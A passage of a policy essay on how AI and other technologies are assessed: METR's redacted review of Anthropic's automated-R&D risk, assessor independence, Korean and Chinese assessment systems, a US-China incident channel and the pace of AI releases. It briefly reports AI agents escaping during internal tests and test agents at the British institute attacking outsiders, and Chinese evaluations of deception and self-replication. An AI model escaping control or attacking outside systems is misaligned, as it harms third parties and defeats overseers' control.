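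The cuts did not give Anthropic control of the findings. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), said the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company announced in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private report put the central estimate just below two. Its writers thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

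A company spokesman could fairly defend the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", since 1.97 is less than two. But a member of the public who heard it would probably have imagined a figure further below two, and only an assessor who had read the private version could have pointed this out. Anthropic did control whether anyone else could check METR's work.

The British and American institutes depend on the same companies for access, and their detailed reports on flaws in the companies' models also stayed private. METR works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its dependence on the companies may therefore affect public bodies that look independent of them, especially if officials rely on METR's methods or judgments when they cannot see the evidence.

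### Why companies keep evidence back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information secret. Some of it would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company presents outside evaluators as the remedy because they can see this information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

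Anthropic also defended the November cuts by arguing that the evidence could speed up other developers. This is a serious argument, because publishing a document that explains how a laboratory doubled its pace could help rivals do the same and make the public less safe. Governments have long classified weapons research for similar reasons.

The same cut can protect both the public and the company's profits, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it served. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. Information that would help a competitor would often interest investors too.

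Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on December 4, saying it could not share the missing material even with the committee. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day. He agreed that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still give it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

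Byrne has the stronger argument, since Anthropic's stated worry was about rivals, and a committee of MPs does not build AI models. The company could reply that documents leak from parliaments. The papers also wouldn't help the committee much unless someone on its side could interpret them. Even METR's researchers, who had weeks of access and a chance to question employees, remained quite unsure how to combine the evidence. An expert office inside the legislature, with security-cleared staff and secure storage, would make Byrne's request easier to grant and more useful.

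Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people cannot develop AI safety standards if they have to rely on judgments whose grounds they cannot see. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants already agree on what honest accounts look like. But researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that an evaluator could mark true or false. Her argument applies better to evidence about how models behave, where other scientists could find mistakes and improve the methods, than to training techniques, which an evaluator could leave out without weakening the science much.

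### People who move between the two sides

Companies can also influence assessors by hiring them. Matt Clifford, who had advised Britain's prime minister on AI, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On July 31, 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They decided he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use what he learned at the agency to the company's advantage, according to the science minister (McDonald 2026).

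The job became public on September 2. Two days later, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a global lobbying role and said that holding both positions was a clear conflict of interest. Clifford resigned as chair on September 6, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The minister let him stay until November 6 under tighter conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

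ARIA pays for research and does not assess models, so this case is only partly comparable. But it shows the weakness of recusal, in which officials step out of decisions where they have an interest. Onwurah asked ministers whether any conflict would be too large for recusal to resolve. At an AI institute, a handful of developers are involved in nearly every test, so an official with ties to one of them would have to step out of most of the work.

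People move in both directions between AI companies and the organizations that assess them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence that either of them favored a company. People who have trained large models are the ones who know how a test can mislead, and if institutes couldn't hire them, developers could easily fool the testers. The risk is more that working at a company shapes what people regard as normal, and that officials might avoid saying certain things about a possible employer.

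Research on industry influence points more to agenda-setting than to jobs. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned companies' control of information. These are informed impressions, not measurements of changed laws, and experts who agree to be interviewed about capture may be more inclined to see it. But they fit the record of assessment bodies, where people with power over an office have found it easier to influence what it studies than to alter its reports.

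### Safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Where it has existed | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with equal numbers from each party | OTA | Agenda and staff, against one party | Members of both parties may avoid a subject |
| Subpoena power | OTA's board | Access to documents | Needs votes from both parties |
| Duty on agencies to supply information | OTA | Evidence that government holds | Does not cover companies |
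| Legal access to models | European Commission | Evidence that developers hold | Needs staff who can interpret it |
| Right to disclose cuts | METR | Honesty about gaps in a report | Readers still cannot see the evidence |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | ARIA, METR | Staff and their judgment | Recusal fails if one company is involved in most decisions |

OTA's safeguards were designed to protect it from politicians and agencies. They would also help an AI institute, but today's institutes mostly lack them. A commerce secretary gave the American center a new mission in 2025, and a board split evenly between the parties would have made him persuade someone from the other side first. But such a board could not have made Anthropic publish METR's evidence.

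Subpoena power comes closer, and the board of a revived OTA would inherit it. The board could not order a company to run a new test, but seven members could subpoena an unredacted report that already exists. The company might fight the subpoena in court, though it would at least have to give a judge its reasons, whereas Byrne received only a letter. Because a subpoena would need votes from both parties, neither party alone could use one to harass a company, but a company with enough allies in either party could block it.

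The European Commission has a legal right of access to models, so a developer can't punish it for criticism by shutting it out. METR and the British testers have no such protection, as became clear when the British testers went 17 days without new American models. Access doesn't help the public if the findings stay secret, so it needs to come with a rule about publication.

METR's right to disclose cuts is the easiest of these safeguards for others to copy. Any government institute could write into its agreements that it will disclose when a developer has removed something and whether its own conclusions depend on the missing part. It could strengthen this right by showing the full text to a small group of cleared outsiders, who would report whether they agreed with its reading of the evidence. It could also set an end date for each cut. Details of how a company speeds up its research should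 lose much of their commercial value within a few years, and releasing them would let other researchers check whether the assessors had been right.

Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR's reliance on donations is an advantage over a firm that relies on developers' fees. Anthropic is also using Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping its clients adopt AI, so the standard may be hard to apply. Free tokens and model access are even harder to classify. METR needs them to do its job, so it depends on the companies day to day even though it doesn't charge them. A government could remove part of that dependence by paying for evaluators' access itself.

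## Assessment run by the state: South Korea, China and other centralized systems

Public funding can make assessors independent of the companies they study, but the government that provides it often also chooses the subjects and receives the results. Both South Korea and China work this way. South Korea is a democracy, so the National Assembly, the press and campaigners can object, whereas China is a centralized one-party state with no independent legislature to check the party.

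### South Korea's yearly study

South Korea made technology assessment a legal duty in 2001, through its Framework Act on Science and Technology. A 2003 pilot study examined the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. By about 2021 the government had completed 21 assessments and related studies, on subjects such as big data, 3D printing and social robots.

KISTEP, a government institute, carries out South Korea's technology assessments. Moonjung Choi of KISTEP describes the procedure in a chapter of *Technology Assessment in a Globalized World* (Hennen, Hahn and colleagues, 2023). Each year a committee of scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars proposes technologies to study, and the science ministry picks one after consulting other ministries. KISTEP then sets up two groups. An expert committee predicts how the technology will develop, studies its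 effects on the economy and society, and drafts recommendations. A Citizen Forum of about 15 people, balanced by age, sex and region, spends one meeting learning about the technology, discusses it in two more rounds, meets the experts and writes its own report. The forum on precision medicine was to meet four times over two months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Precision Medicine' Technology Impact Assessment... Discussion on the Era of Customized Healthcare*.

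The final report goes to a presidential advisory council on science and technology, along with an account of what the ministries did about the previous year's recommendations. The account gives officials a reason to read the recommendations, and it resembles the written reply that would make citizen panels harder to ignore. But the ministries report on their own performance to a council that advises the president they serve.

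In the 2015 study of genome editing, the experts and citizens called for more research on safety, new rules for edited crops and meat, and a public consensus before anyone edited human embryos. A debating contest for high school students followed in 2017, and a seminar for citizens, journalists and interested parties in 2019. When KISTEP held a review of the study after five years, some participants said the government should have done more to turn it into policy. Choi credits the study with livelier public discussion but does not name a law that came from it. On the TAMI group's scale, that is a change in knowledge and perhaps in opinion, but not in action.

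The ministry that picks the subject also promotes new technology, and Choi says the studies mainly aim to find the direction that will increase a technology's benefits. A ministry with that goal can avoid a subject that would embarrass one of its own programs. Japan's bureaus had the same conflict when they assessed their own projects in the 1970s. South Korea's newer AI law similarly combines strategy, promotion and regulation in a single act, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025). ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, worries more that the rules will hurt the industry than that the industry will weaken the rules.

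KISTEP's forecasting has a firmer place in government than its assessments do. According to Choi and Choi, the institute's surveys of expert opinion help determine the strategic technologies in the science plan that the government must write every five years. The fourth round of forecasting also looked at possible harms. The government is now preparing its sixth plan, and KISTEP lists a public hearing on it in June 2026.

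In the early 1990s, scholars and social movements pressed the South Korean government to let citizens take part in science and technology policy, and the government gradually did so, according to Chang and Han's *Participatory Science and Technology Policy-Making in Korea*. Choi has since suggested letting researchers watch the citizens' discussions and write up their opinions. This would save the citizens effort but take away their control of the conclusions. In the Danish method, that control kept organizers from softening a panel's report.

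A newer exercise gives citizens a narrower role. In July 2026 the science ministry began recruiting 200 members of the public to help judge AI models that companies are building with state support, according to *독자 AI 모델 텍스트 평가에 국민도 참여…공모 시작* (박, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. They were to try the models as users, alongside expert reviewers and standard tests. This can show which model people prefer, but nobody asked them whether the state should pay for such models. In a survey reported by Digital Today, 32 percent of respondents thought AI policy did not sufficiently reflect citizens' opinions, and 19.3 percent thought it did.

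### Forecasting and ethics review in China

Chinese officials have long asked experts which technologies to develop, but much less often which ones might do harm. *Foresight for Policymaking* (Mu 2017), a presentation by a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, traces such consultation to the science plan of 1956, for which more than a thousand scientists helped set priorities. The science ministry ran its first national selection of key technologies from 1992 to 1995. The ministry and the national academies have run similar exercises every few years since.

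The largest exercise Mu describes was done to prepare China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. Organizers began with more than 10,000 candidate technologies, cut them to 2,087 and then 428, and chose 100. They asked experts when each technology would be ready, what it would cost, who would pay for the research and whether foreign patents would be an obstacle. Technologies made the final list only if they were expected to bring large economic, social or environmental gains. The organizers also concluded that China led the world in 17 percent of the technologies they compared and trailed in 52 percent. None of the questions Mu lists were about side effects, so the exercise was closer to industrial planning than to technology assessment.

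It was also less influential than its size suggests. Mu reports that before 2012 no systematic arrangement connected foresight to policymaking, although the academy delivered its findings to officials and published several books for the public. Even a powerful state with plenty of experts had to set up a way for reports to inform decisions, which Japan also lacked.

The closest Chinese equivalent of a European assessment institute is the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), a think tank under the science ministry. It took part in an EU-funded project on responsible research and innovation, a European approach that asks scientists to consider the effects of their work early and to involve the public. Lei Huang, a Chinese researcher working in Germany, writes in Hennen and colleagues that the approach has spread quickly among Chinese scholars and that the government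 has used the language of responsible AI in national policy. Few Chinese publications yet address technology assessment as such. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2024) found in *China’s progress in technology assessment* that policymakers had adopted research ethics, responsible innovation and open science to varying degrees. European institutes developed responsible research and innovation partly to let the public question a project's purpose, but Chinese officials can adopt the parts about ethics and transparency in research without giving anyone outside the government that role.

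Ethics review has gone furthest, because the state could make it a rule. *Ethics Assessment in Different Countries* (Ming, Douglas and colleagues, 2015) describes a government-led system divided by ministry. The agriculture ministry issued safety rules for genetically engineered crops in 1996 and set up an expert committee on them in 2002. The health ministry created a medical ethics committee in 2000.

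In 2018 the biologist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A foreign journalist had found traces of the project in a public register, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within days. Investigators later found that he had forged the ethics approval. A court sent him to prison in 2019, and lawmakers then made implanting edited embryos a crime. Chinese rules that took effect in December 2023 require institutions doing sensitive research in medicine, biology or AI to have an ethics committee of at least seven people, including someone from outside the institution. Some projects, including algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting people's safety, also need a second review by outside experts.

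Each institution appoints the committee that reviews its own scientists, a weakness that Western universities share. The rules give the public no part in choosing what the committees examine, and reviewers look at one project at a time. They can check whether the subjects of a face recognition study gave consent, but their job doesn't include assessing how face recognition has affected public life.

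### How China assesses AI

China required assessments of public AI services before the United States or the European Union did. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

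A 2024 technical standard requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and violation of privacy. Testers draw 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible because a company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone, and it sends the report to the regulator, whose local offices also test the service.

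The regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed the process, 302 of them by the end of 2024, but not the assessments. A user can find out that a chatbot is on the list, but not how it scored on privacy or how close it came to failing. Unlike the work of most assessment bodies, the process leads to decisions. It combines assessment with regulation, as the three American bills would, and the regulator decides whether a company may offer a service before the service reaches the public.

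"Security" in these rules covers both dangers to the public and criticism of the ruling party. A model that gave an honest account of a banned political subject could fail for the same legal reason as one that spread a fraudster's script. Part of companies' testing therefore protects the government from criticism by its citizens. The rules also exempt research and development not offered to the public in China. They would not cover an agent that escaped during internal tests, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did, although China's general cybersecurity laws would still apply.

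Chinese researchers study the same dangers as the British and American institutes, and they publish some of the results. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception of people and uncontrolled self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people, and the researchers could not rule out yellow for help with biological and chemical weapons. The unflattering findings about Chinese models concerned risks that the government also wants to avoid. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it competes with the developers it evaluates.

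The China AI Safety and Development Association represents this research abroad. It began in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, as a network of existing universities, government think tanks and laboratories, including the one in Shanghai. Its founders gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart, but did not give it the staff, budget or early access to unreleased models that Britain gave its institute. China is not among the ten members of the international network of AI institutes.

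The table compares who controls each kind of assessment in the two countries.

| Work | Who commissions it | Who receives the results | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's yearly study | Science ministry | Ministries and presidential council | Report, open forum and booklet |
| Chinese technology foresight | Science ministry and academies | Planners | Some reports and books |
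| Chinese ethics review | The researchers' institution | The institution, and outside experts for some projects | Usually nothing |
| Chinese security assessment of AI services | The company, because the law requires it | Internet regulator | List of services on file |
| Chinese laboratories' risk evaluations | The laboratory | Other researchers and officials | What the laboratory publishes |

Chinese testers also face limits on what they can publish. A 2021 regulation restricts people who find a security flaw in a network product from publishing it before the maker has a fix, and from passing unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the maker. Makers must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Late that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw in a widely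 used piece of software. One of its engineers had found the flaw and told the American foundation that maintains the software, and that warning protected computers around the world.

### India and Russia

India has an independent legislature and a lively press, but its technology assessment is weak. A 1983 policy statement called for expert groups to advise on imports of sophisticated technology, and this led to the Technology Information, Forecasting and Assessment Council (TIFAC) in the science department. In Hennen and colleagues, Krishna Ravi Srinivas of an Indian policy institute credits TIFAC with useful forecasting and support for new industries, but finds that no agency coordinates assessment and that many bodies claim to do it without a clear method. Ministries mostly evaluate their own programs internally.

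India's most open assessment was of a genetically modified eggplant. The regulator's experts cleared it for planting in 2009. The environment minister then held public meetings in seven cities, where farmers, scientists and campaigners argued about it. He declared a moratorium in February 2010. Supporters of the crop thought he had given in to loud opposition. Whether or not they were right, the meetings gave objectors access to a minister who could stop the crop, without the need for an assessment office.

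In Russia, technology assessment happens mostly in universities. Aleksandra Kazakova and Elena Gavrilina, who teach at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, report in the same book that the university has set up bachelor's and master's programs in the field. They wrote in about 2021 that the practice still had no institution of its own in Russia and was "a largely foreign experience". Training engineers to think about consequences may improve their designs, but professors have no client expecting a report from them.

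Kazakova and Gavrilina add that the Soviet state did assess its technologies, industry by industry, inside the agencies responsible for them. Its nuclear program shows the danger of keeping assessments there. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers knew about the flaw but did not correct it at other plants in time or properly warn the operators, and the flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. The responsible agency had an accurate assessment, but nobody outside the agency could ask what it had done in response.

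### Whether rulers hear bad news

Many people in the field think technology assessment makes little sense without democracy. In their closing chapter, Hennen and colleagues write that the Western idea of it depends on independent science and open public debate. But they argue that assessment can grow under any government, even without a free parliament, if people can hold an honest public dialogue about technology, if only in niches and within limits. Hahn (2019), in *Towards a Global Technology Assessment*, likewise based a comparison of Germany, China and India on ethics and public engagement, and a state can offer some of both without an independent legislature.

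The opposing argument is that a government that stays in power for decades will suffer the consequences of its own mistakes, so it has good reason to seek accurate warnings. It can also act on them without waiting for a coalition, a court or an election. The Chinese leadership has long read confidential reports by journalists at the state news agency on subjects that newspapers could not cover, which suggests that it knows its public media are a poor guide. On this view, an expert who can speak frankly in private may have more effect than one whose report gets used in a partisan dispute, as OTA's work on missile defense was.

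Subordinates decide what information reaches top officials, and they may be punished for reporting bad news or for having caused it. Four Chinese cases show how much depends on whether a warning can bypass them.

The first case is the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze River. In the late 1980s the government had 412 experts study whether to build it. Nine of them refused to sign the conclusions, citing problems such as silt, flooding and the number of people who would have to move. The journalist Dai Qing published a book of critical essays and interviews in early 1989. After the crackdown on protesters that June, the authorities banned the book and jailed her for ten months. When the National People's Congress voted in 1992, about a third of the delegates opposed the dam, abstained or did not vote, an unusually high share for that body, but the project went ahead. In 2011 the government acknowledged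 urgent problems with resettlement, the environment and landslides. The critics were not right about everything, and the dam produces a great deal of electricity. But the government's own experts had warned officials, and the ban kept people from pressing for answers while the design could still change.

China's response to SARS in 2003 is the best evidence that a centralized state can learn quickly from a warning. Officials understated the number of cases in Beijing until foreign media reported figures that Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon, had sent to journalists. Within about two weeks the leadership had dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. It then built a computer system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities.

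The same system failed in Wuhan in December 2019, when local officials wanted to approve reports of the new pneumonia before hospitals filed them. On January 3, 2020, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. An official inquiry later found the reprimand improper. The government confirmed on January 20 that the disease was spreading between people and locked the city down three days later. Once the leadership acted, it moved faster than almost any democracy did, but it had already lost more than two weeks.

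Air pollution is a happier case, in which the warning reached the Chinese government through a channel that its officials did not control. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published its own measurements of fine particles, which often showed much worse air than official reports did. In 2012 a Chinese minister told foreign embassies to stop, but residents were already comparing the numbers, and the government began to publish its own. A national plan followed in 2013, and by 2017 the average level in Beijing had fallen by about a third. Few democracies have cut pollution that quickly.

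These cases are a poor sample. A confidential report that led officials to cancel a dangerous project would leave no public trace, so the successes of private advice are hard to count. Warnings that officials buried are also hard to count if no disaster exposed them. Democracies suppress warnings too, as British officials did over mad cow disease. Epidemics and smog also differ from new technologies because people can see the harm.

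Still, the cases favor a position between the two sides. A country does not seem to need an independent legislature to produce a good assessment or to act on one. South Korea puts the work in the executive, and China acted decisively on SARS and smog. But in both Chinese cases, it helped that the responsible officials could not silence someone who revealed the problem. Legislatures, courts and newspapers routinely supply such people. China had them by luck, a stubborn surgeon for SARS and a foreign embassy for smog, and the surgeon's success did not protect the next doctor who raised an alarm.

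Assessors of AI in a centralized state can be useful on dangers that the government shares with its people, while telling the public very little about dangers that come from the government. The Chinese leadership has strong reasons to want honest reports about models that could escape control or help terrorists, and the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations suggest that researchers can publish on those subjects. The leadership has much less reason to welcome a study of how the police use AI to watch citizens, because the state is the user.

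### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to set up ways of warning each other. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to hold talks on AI, according to Zhu (2026) in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had urged such talks in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* because of Anthropic's Mythos model, and wanted the two governments to build a common understanding before negotiating terms.

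When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. The sentences about the channel do not define an incident or name the office that will answer messages.

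China has asked for technical talks more than political ones. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation and that China was still deciding which ministries to send. The choice was not obvious, because the internet regulator, the science ministry and the industry ministry are each responsible for part of AI policy. An essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing criticizes China for not setting a clear public agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to managing risks together.

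Assessors would have to supply much of the information that passes through the channel. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital network in the other. The attacked government needs to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate, which model was involved and how to stop it. Only people who can examine the model and its records can answer those questions. They also have to notice the incident, and the British institute took three days to notice that its own test agents had attacked outsiders.

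American assessors already know a good deal about Chinese models, because many of the best are open-weight, but they lack information about accidents inside Chinese laboratories. China's security assessments cover services for the public, and the results stay with the regulator. Chinese testers might also hesitate to describe an unpublished security flaw to a foreign government, given the 2021 regulation and Alibaba's experience. An incident channel would work better if Chinese law named an office allowed to share such details.

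Chinese testers cannot check the strongest American models as American testers checked DeepSeek and Kimi, because those models are closed and their developers do not offer them to users in China. The developers are unlikely to give them early access, since even the British lost theirs for a time. Chinese officials also have reason to doubt the American center's motives, after the commerce secretary used its study of DeepSeek to argue against foreign AI. They would need some way to distinguish its safety warnings from efforts to promote American products. The center could help by publishing its test methods and by sharing its findings with Chinese developers before releasing them, as it does with American companies.

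The two sides could start by testing the same open model, which neither has to keep secret. Testers in both countries could run the same tests of its resistance to misuse and compare scores. If the scores differed, they would learn whose methods were at fault before an emergency arose. They would have to leave out tests involving biological weapons, because the questions themselves could help an attacker.

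Nuclear accidents offer an imperfect precedent. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl explosion only after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout, and later that year governments agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of such accidents. Each country could sign knowing that the others had instruments to detect a concealed accident. An AI agent that gets loose inside a laboratory produces no fallout for other countries to detect, so for now each government would have to rely on what the other's assessors know and are allowed to disclose.

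## Whether AI is too fast and too broad for the old designs

Governments that want to warn each other about a runaway AI agent will need answers within hours. The assessment bodies that legislatures created before AI often took more than a year to answer a question, and some researchers think these bodies' methods can't keep up with AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on analyzing AI policy, calls traditional deliberation "ill-equipped for the speed and complexity" of AI.

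Others reply that earlier technologies raised the same worry. OTA's founding law begins with the finding that technology "continues to change and expand rapidly", so Congress in 1972 saw speed as a reason to set up an assessment office.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this worry its best-known form in 1980. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." For example, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust only in the 1950s, after the city had grown up around driving.

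In July 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI applied the same reasoning to AI, warning that governments need evidence to act well but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). In Genus and Stirling's account, he advised governments to make choices they could reverse cheaply, keep several technical options open, prefer projects with low fixed costs, and go on looking for mistakes after a technology is in use. He distrusted projects, such as nuclear power, that have long lead times, very large units and their own infrastructure.

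By this standard, some parts of the AI industry are much easier to correct than others. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon, even if customers object. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Data centers resemble Collingridge's power stations because they cost billions and take years of heavy use to pay off. A legislature worried about entrenchment therefore has more reason to act quickly on open releases and new data centers than on a closed chatbot.

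The historical record is less gloomy than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that industrial democracies controlled many risks well. Regulators often understood how an unfamiliar technology could do harm. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. The risks of nuclear power and aviation were harder to calculate, but a few expert operators ran those systems and could build in several layers of protection. In the 1970s, biologists paused early gene-splicing experiments while they assessed the danger, and the public agencies that funded such research could set conditions on it.

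The article counts AI among the hard cases, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each is a loose collection of methods that the public treats as one thing, and its effects depend heavily on how people use it. A law aimed at such a category can easily restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. The article also argues that technology assessment has rarely guided decisions in advance and has sometimes become little more than a procedure.

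Like nuclear power, AI is easier to oversee in one way, because few companies can train the strongest models and governments know where to find them. But regulators understand less about how a model could cause harm than they do about exhaust fumes. The author acknowledges that catching up late works only if people can repair the damage. Countries cleaned up cars after millions were on the road, but they could not undo an epidemic that a model had helped to start.

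### Report times and release times

People who quote OTA's usual pace overstate how certain it is. The figure of 18 months to two years for a full study comes from a 1995 newspaper article, and the Congressional Research Service found no data to check it. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University estimated 18 months or more. OTA was not unusually slow, either. Peter Blair, a former OTA official who worked at the National Academies for twenty years, told Statecraft that the Academies struggled with lateness perhaps more than OTA did.

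AI companies work on a much shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, followed by versions 4.1 in August, 4.5 in November and 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and publicly launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| OTA full study | 18 months to two years |
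| OTA review of lie detectors, 1983 | A little over eight months |
| Danish-style consensus conference | 2 to 12 months |
| Gap between Claude Opus versions, May 2025 to February 2026 | 10 to 16 weeks |
| Average gap between OpenAI versions, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | About 8 weeks |
| Answer from the office proposed in H.R. 10946 | 2 weeks |
| British institute's automated tests of a model | 1 to 2 weeks |

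At that rate, OpenAI would have gone through nine or ten versions during one of OTA's shorter full studies. Counting versions overstates the problem because some change little, so the growth of models' abilities is a better measure. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a study of the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. For the best systems, that length rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August 2025. An OTA team that relied on the January figure would have been off by a factor of three by August.

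Other findings last much longer. OTA's 1983 arithmetic on lie detectors is still sound. Representative Rush Holt said in 2006, eleven years after the office closed, that many of its reports were still useful. A measurement of one model's hacking skill may go out of date in months, but a study of which hospitals run software that nobody can repair, or of who should pay when an AI agent does damage, would stay useful through many model releases. A slow office can leave the measurements to laboratories and work on questions like these.

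### What faster advice gives up

Blair supports a mix of quick reports and full assessments, and says OTA was moving in that direction when it closed. But he says the Congressional Research Service, which answers members quickly, relies mostly on published work. If researchers have published little on a subject, someone has to bring experts together and work out an answer. Researchers have usually published little about a new AI model, so a two-week answer would often repeat the developer's own account, which the office is supposed to check. Four-page briefings like those of Britain's POST have the same weakness, since outside reviewers can correct a summary but can't supply evidence that nobody has collected.

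Quick work can also damage an office's reputation for balance. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation praised OTA's quality controls but raised concerns about bias, especially in work that OTA's congressional board had neither requested nor reviewed. Its main example was Carter's paper on missile defense. If a revived office answered dozens of questions a month, its board could not review most of the answers, and one careless memo on a divisive subject might lead one political party to distrust the office.

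In OTA's early years, some critics complained that it produced too many short analyses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others later complained that it concentrated on long studies and neglected the committees.

The International AI Safety Report is a well-documented attempt to speed up a large scientific review. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists more than 100 expert contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the writers made the final decisions on content. Like OTA, they set out evidence without recommending policies.

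The first edition came out in January 2025, and later that year its editors decided that a yearly report was too slow. They published a short update on capabilities and risks on October 15 and another on safeguards on November 25. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

The updates mainly gave up coverage, since each dealt with one theme. Readers in October learned how much more capable the models had become but had to wait six weeks for the review of safeguards. The writers kept their outside advisers, but these gave only technical feedback on the November update (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Limiting their role saves time because no government can hold up the text. Member governments of the UN's climate panel approve the summary of each report line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. Governments make no such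 commitment to the AI report.

Standing monitoring comes closest to what Collingridge recommended. Staff track the same measures continuously, as the British institute does in its reports on AI trends, instead of starting a study when a legislator asks. They can then compare a new model with its predecessors as soon as they have tested it. But they see only what they decided in advance to measure. A team that tracks hacking and biology will have little to offer a committee that asks about teenagers' friendships with chatbots. Monitoring also lacks OTA's advisory panels, where people with opposing views argued over each result before publication, so much of the balance depends on who chose the measures.

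### One technology, every committee

AI is also hard to fit into the way legislatures divide their work. Electricity belonged mainly to the energy committees, but the committees on banking, farming, defense, schools and the courts may all have questions about the same AI model. The UN panel's report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Older designs were meant for subjects with clearer limits, and South Korea's yearly study and the Danish conferences normally covered one topic at a time.

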